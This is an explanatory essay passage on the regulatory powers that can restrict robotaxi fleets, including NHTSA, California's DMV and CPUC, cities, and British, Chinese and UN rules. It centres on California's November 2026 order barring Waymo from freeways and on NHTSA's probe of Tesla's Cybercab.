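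The RAND result is a good argument against long pauses, but it doesn't show how the public would react to a preventable death. A pause might reassure people that a company takes faults seriously, or convince them that its cars are dangerous. To be worthwhile, a four-week pause would have to reduce the chance of a scandal by 8 points, which is a lot to expect. Restricting 5% of the fleet's miles for the same period would have to reduce it by only about 0.4 points.

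## Who can make a company restrict its fleet

Waymo itself decided to restrict its cars after the San Antonio flood and to return them to the freeways in the summer of 2026. American robotaxi companies make most such decisions, but several public bodies can overrule them.

| Body | What it can require | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Crash reports, answers to its questions, recalls | Days for serious crash reports, but months or years for a recall that the company resists |
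| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Limits on where, when and how many cars drive, or a complete stop | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise usually after 30 days' notice |
| California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) | Conditions for carrying paying passengers | Months for a new approval |
| Emergency officials in California | That cars leave or avoid an area | The company has two minutes to instruct its cars |

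### NHTSA's powers

NHTSA doesn't issue a general permit for driverless cars, so it can't revoke one. Its most regular source of information is the crash reports that companies must file under an order first issued in 2021. They reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). But the order doesn't cover a car that enters a closed lane without crashing, so NHTSA wouldn't have learned of any of Waymo's 24 closed-lane entries through it.

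If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens an investigation, demands data and may ask for a recall. If the company refuses, NHTSA has to publish an initial finding, hear the company's response and issue a formal order, which it may then have to defend in court. No robotaxi company seems to have let a dispute go that far. The threat of an order is still useful, but the process is slow. NHTSA began investigating Waymo's collisions with gates and chains in May 2024, and the recall came a year later.

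A recall query doesn't oblige a company to stop its cars, and it can also come late. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus remedy on November 6, 2026, according to Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026). That was almost a year after the last car had received the update.

NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need its special permission. Under the agency's exemption programme, Zoox had to report its smoke incident within five days, even though its car had not hit anything. In February 2020, NHTSA suspended passenger rides on EasyMile's driverless shuttles in ten states after one shuttle in Ohio braked suddenly and a passenger fell from a seat. EasyMile was using the shuttles under a federal permission that NHTSA could restrict.

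No federal standard yet specifies how well an ADS must drive. NHTSA says it is preparing competency standards, which would presumably list what an ADS must be able to do. These would make recalls easier to enforce, because a vehicle that fails a federal standard must be recalled even if nobody has shown that the failure poses an unreasonable risk. But a standard can only test for hazards NHTSA has anticipated, so the agency would still need its defect powers for the rest.

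### Tesla's Cybercab

The Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla put the first Cybercabs into service in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next day. The investigation covers an estimated 1,000 cars, but only 45 were registered in Texas at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026).

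NHTSA is investigating how Tesla concluded that the Cybercab meets federal standards, not anything the cars did on the road. American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles comply. A vehicle that doesn't meet the standards needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox obtained one for its robotaxi, which also lacks a steering wheel. Tesla hadn't applied, and its engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said that the Cybercab wouldn't be subject to the limit, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. Michael Brooks, who heads the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the car complies.

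If Brooks is right, every Cybercab has the same problem, and Tesla can't add the missing brake pedals through a wireless update. Tesla plans to add more cars and could still apply for an exemption. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards to remove what it calls "unnecessary barriers" to such vehicles, so it may drop the disputed requirements before a court rules on them.

### California's new rules

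Until April 2026, the DMV's only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's permit, which it had done to two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of its ADS shutting down. Tiny rounding errors may have caused a diagnostic check to wrongly flag the car as out of position. The DMV took away Pony.ai's permit, while NHTSA accepted a software repair to the three affected cars.

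The DMV had so few options that it sometimes had to negotiate. According to the California Assembly paper, the DMV didn't want to shut down Cruise's service in August 2023, after the company's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, so it arranged for Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily.

Under rules it adopted on April 28, 2026, the California DMV can limit a fleet's size, operating area, road types, weather conditions or hours, or require an employee in each car. It normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act immediately if, for example, a company has misrepresented safety information or its cars pose an "imminent hazard".

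The DMV can also immediately suspend cars whose automated driving system is under an open NHTSA recall. This rule fits robotaxis badly. Waymo's recall over closed freeway lanes covers all 4,488 of its cars, and Waymo had no software remedy when it filed the recall. On a plain reading, the DMV could have suspended every Waymo car in California that day, including those on city streets, where this fault doesn't arise. It didn't, but the possibility gives companies a reason to delay a recall until they have a repair ready.

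The rules also place tighter controls on where a company drives than on what software it uses. A company needs approval before it adds a type of road, a new area or a different model of car, raises its top speed by more than 15 mph, or extends its hours. Ordinary software releases aren't on the list, so Waymo apparently wouldn't need the DMV's approval to repeat its August 2025 release, which made its cars drive on too early at school buses. Requiring approval for every release would also delay fixes, so leaving releases off the list is defensible, but it makes monitoring after a release more important.

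Since July 1, 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must normally pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. After a traffic stop, the officer can leave the notice in the car, so the DMV may depend on the company to report its own violation.

The notices carry no set penalty. Koopman said in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* that a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, but that keeping count of violations might be enough to motivate it. He said the important thing is what happens after a notice is issued. The Assembly's staff found it unclear what the DMV would do with the notices. Publishing the number of violations per million miles every quarter would at least let outsiders see whether an update had worked.

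### The freeway order of November 11, 2026

The DMV used its new power to impose immediate restrictions when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said the cars posed an imminent hazard because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). The DMV also cited the earlier restrictions and repairs, which had not prevented new incidents. Under the old rules, it could only have suspended Waymo's whole California service or asked Waymo to cooperate.

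Press accounts give different dates for the incident near Burlingame, so it is unclear how fast the DMV acted. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, six days before the order. KQED places it in the following week, which fits the three events of November 9 in Waymo's recall and would mean that the DMV acted within two days. The public did not learn of the order until November 17.

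Waymo added its own restrictions at the same time, on November 10 and 11, and all 4,488 cars had an interim measure by November 11, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. So the order may have made little difference to where the cars drove that week. It mattered more afterwards, because Waymo could no longer decide by itself when to return to California's freeways. Waymo had made that decision alone in the summer, and its cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

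To get the order lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The DMV's rules require it to lift the restriction if it is satisfied that Waymo has corrected the problem. But the DMV has not said how many closures the cars must handle correctly or who will check the results, so Waymo has no clear target and outsiders cannot judge whether the standard is strict.

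The order changed Waymo's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Testing with a driver requires a separate permit, so Waymo can probably still collect evidence in California with a specialist at the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) suggests such tests might take place outside the state.

Waymo could contest the order by requesting a hearing within five days of receiving it. The DMV would have to hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, but the cars would stay off the freeways in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its officers would decide the case, so the hearing is a weak check on a mistaken order. Waymo has said only that it is working with the DMV to resume.

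The DMV has authority only in California, but Waymo also stopped its freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which it can resume without California's permission. The national pause was still in place on November 23, according to KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026). In that interview, Andrew Hawkins of The Verge said Waymo had already updated its whole fleet to address "these exact issues". He probably meant the hand-signal update, since the closed-lane recall had no software remedy.

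The CPUC decides whether Waymo may charge passengers for rides, and its process shows how much longer it takes to expand a service than to restrict one. The DMV approved a wider operating scope for Waymo in November 2025, but the CPUC (2026) didn't approve the matching passenger safety plan until August 14, 2026.

### What cities can do

American cities bear much of the burden of stalled robotaxis but usually can't restrict the service. During the power cut in San Francisco, the mayor could only ask Waymo to remove its cars, and Austin's school district could only ask the company to stay off the roads at school-bus hours. Texas law bars cities from regulating driverless cars, although a 2025 law gave the state's motor vehicle department the power to suspend or restrict companies.

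California's new rules give local emergency officials one direct power, which is to send a company an electronic boundary. The company then has two minutes to tell its cars to leave the area or stay out. The cars may take longer to get out, especially if traffic is blocked. Once officials give notice that they want to use this system, a company has up to 30 business days to provide the information needed to set it up, so a city that hasn't prepared can't count on it in an emergency.

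Companies must also answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the car's situation, and the company must have staff who can immobilise the car or let a responder move it.

These powers are for emergencies. If robotaxis delay buses every morning, a city can keep records and take them to the state. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo's cars, and its emergency department logs dozens of incidents a month, GSMinfo reports. These records matter because they don't come from the company, although nobody has checked whether they are complete. The city also uses geofences to keep robotaxis away from large events.

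### Britain, China and the United Nations

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, more of the control comes before the cars enter service. A self-driving vehicle needs government authorisation, and the government's safety principles have to aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how each vehicle drives. The government can fine that company, order it to fix a problem, or suspend the authorisation. Withholding safety information, an issue in the Cruise case, can be a crime. The act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

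Most of this is still untested. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, and to allow pilot services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Under that scheme, a service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local taxi licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. London can therefore refuse a robotaxi service, a power San Francisco doesn't have. Waymo plans to enter London soon, according to GSMinfo.

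After the Wuhan stall of March 2026, China suspended new licences for driverless cars, including those of Baidu's competitors. This prevents a suspected fault from spreading to more cars, but doesn't by itself take existing cars off the road. It is a reasonable first step when the cause is unknown and existing fleets are small. But without a public finding on the cause, other companies can't easily check whether their cars have the same fault. American recall reports are public, though they often include too little about causes.

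In January 2026, a working party of the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations approved draft common rules for automated driving and sent them on for a vote that June. The draft requires a company to present a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough), pass an audit of how it manages safety, and keep reporting problems once its cars are in service. New UN regulations usually take at least six months after adoption to come into force, so probably no one has used these rules to restrict a fleet yet.

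National authorities would be responsible for enforcement. The United States and China, which have the largest robotaxi fleets, don't belong to the UN agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals, so they wouldn't have to apply a regulation made under it.

### Company judgment and outside judgment

Companies can act faster than any regulator because they have the sensor recordings and control the software. Waymo restricted every affected car on the day one of them drove into floodwater. It had the car's data within hours, while a regulator would first have had to learn of the event and request the recording. Many of the reports California now requires, such as those on cars stuck in traffic lanes, are quarterly, which is too slow for a new fault.

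But a company has other reasons to keep driving. Suppose that a week off the freeways would cost it $5 million in lost fares, and that staying on them would cause $8 million in expected harm, of which the company would pay $3 million. Leaving the freeways would be better overall, but the company would save $2 million by staying. Damage to its reputation reduces that saving and may sometimes eliminate it. The company's engineers may also honestly overrate their own repair.

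Regulators can make the opposite mistake and restrict too much. If the expected harm were only $2 million, the cars should keep driving. But an official might restrict them anyway, because the public may blame the official for a crash that an order would have prevented, while hardly anyone will blame the official for crashes among passengers who switched to human drivers. It is therefore important for a regulator to restrict only the dangerous roads and to publish what evidence it would need to lift the restriction. In November, California restricted only the dangerous roads but did not publish what evidence it would need.

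I think an outside decision about restricting a fleet is most valuable after a repair has failed. By November, Waymo had twice taken measures to keep its cars out of closed lanes, but they had kept entering them. Waymo still knew more about the software than the DMV did, but it had been wrong about whether the problem was under control.

### One federal rule or fifty

The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Waymo and Zoox, has long argued for national rules instead of separate rules in each state. The cars run the same software in Phoenix and Los Angeles, so it makes little sense for two states to reach different conclusions about whether it is safe. If each state required different equipment, companies would have to build different cars. Companies may also have to report the same crash to several agencies.

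Federal law already prevents a state from setting its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard covers. The law firm Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that federal law may override some of California's design requirements, such as a cabin indicator that shows when the ADS is driving. It also reports that leading state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the new rules. The California Teamsters union has threatened legal action over the rules, and its members have since demanded that the state revoke Waymo's licence, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* (2026).

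The states' best reply is that the federal government has traditionally regulated vehicles while states license drivers, and an ADS is both vehicle and driver. A state that can suspend a dangerous human driver has a good claim to restrict software that drives thousands of cars on its roads. States also run the highway patrols and maintain many of the roads where these failures occur.

Federal regulators are also loosening some rules. They recently let driverless trucks stopped on the shoulder use warning beacons on the cab. Todd Spencer, the president of a truckers' association, said that "relaxing safety standards" should alarm everyone on the highway, Land Line reported. This exemption seems minor, since drivers can still see a flashing beacon. The lack of a federal standard for how an ADS drives is a much better reason for states to keep their powers.

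The industry's argument is strong for equipment, crash reports and driving tests, where fifty sets of state rules would add cost and probably little safety. It is much weaker for emergency restrictions. California's freeway order required no change to the cars and left Waymo free to drive on freeways elsewhere. NHTSA has no comparable way to quickly bar an ordinary robotaxi fleet from one type of road. If Congress took this power from the states without giving it to NHTSA, a company whose repair had failed could keep using those roads for months while federal investigators built their case.
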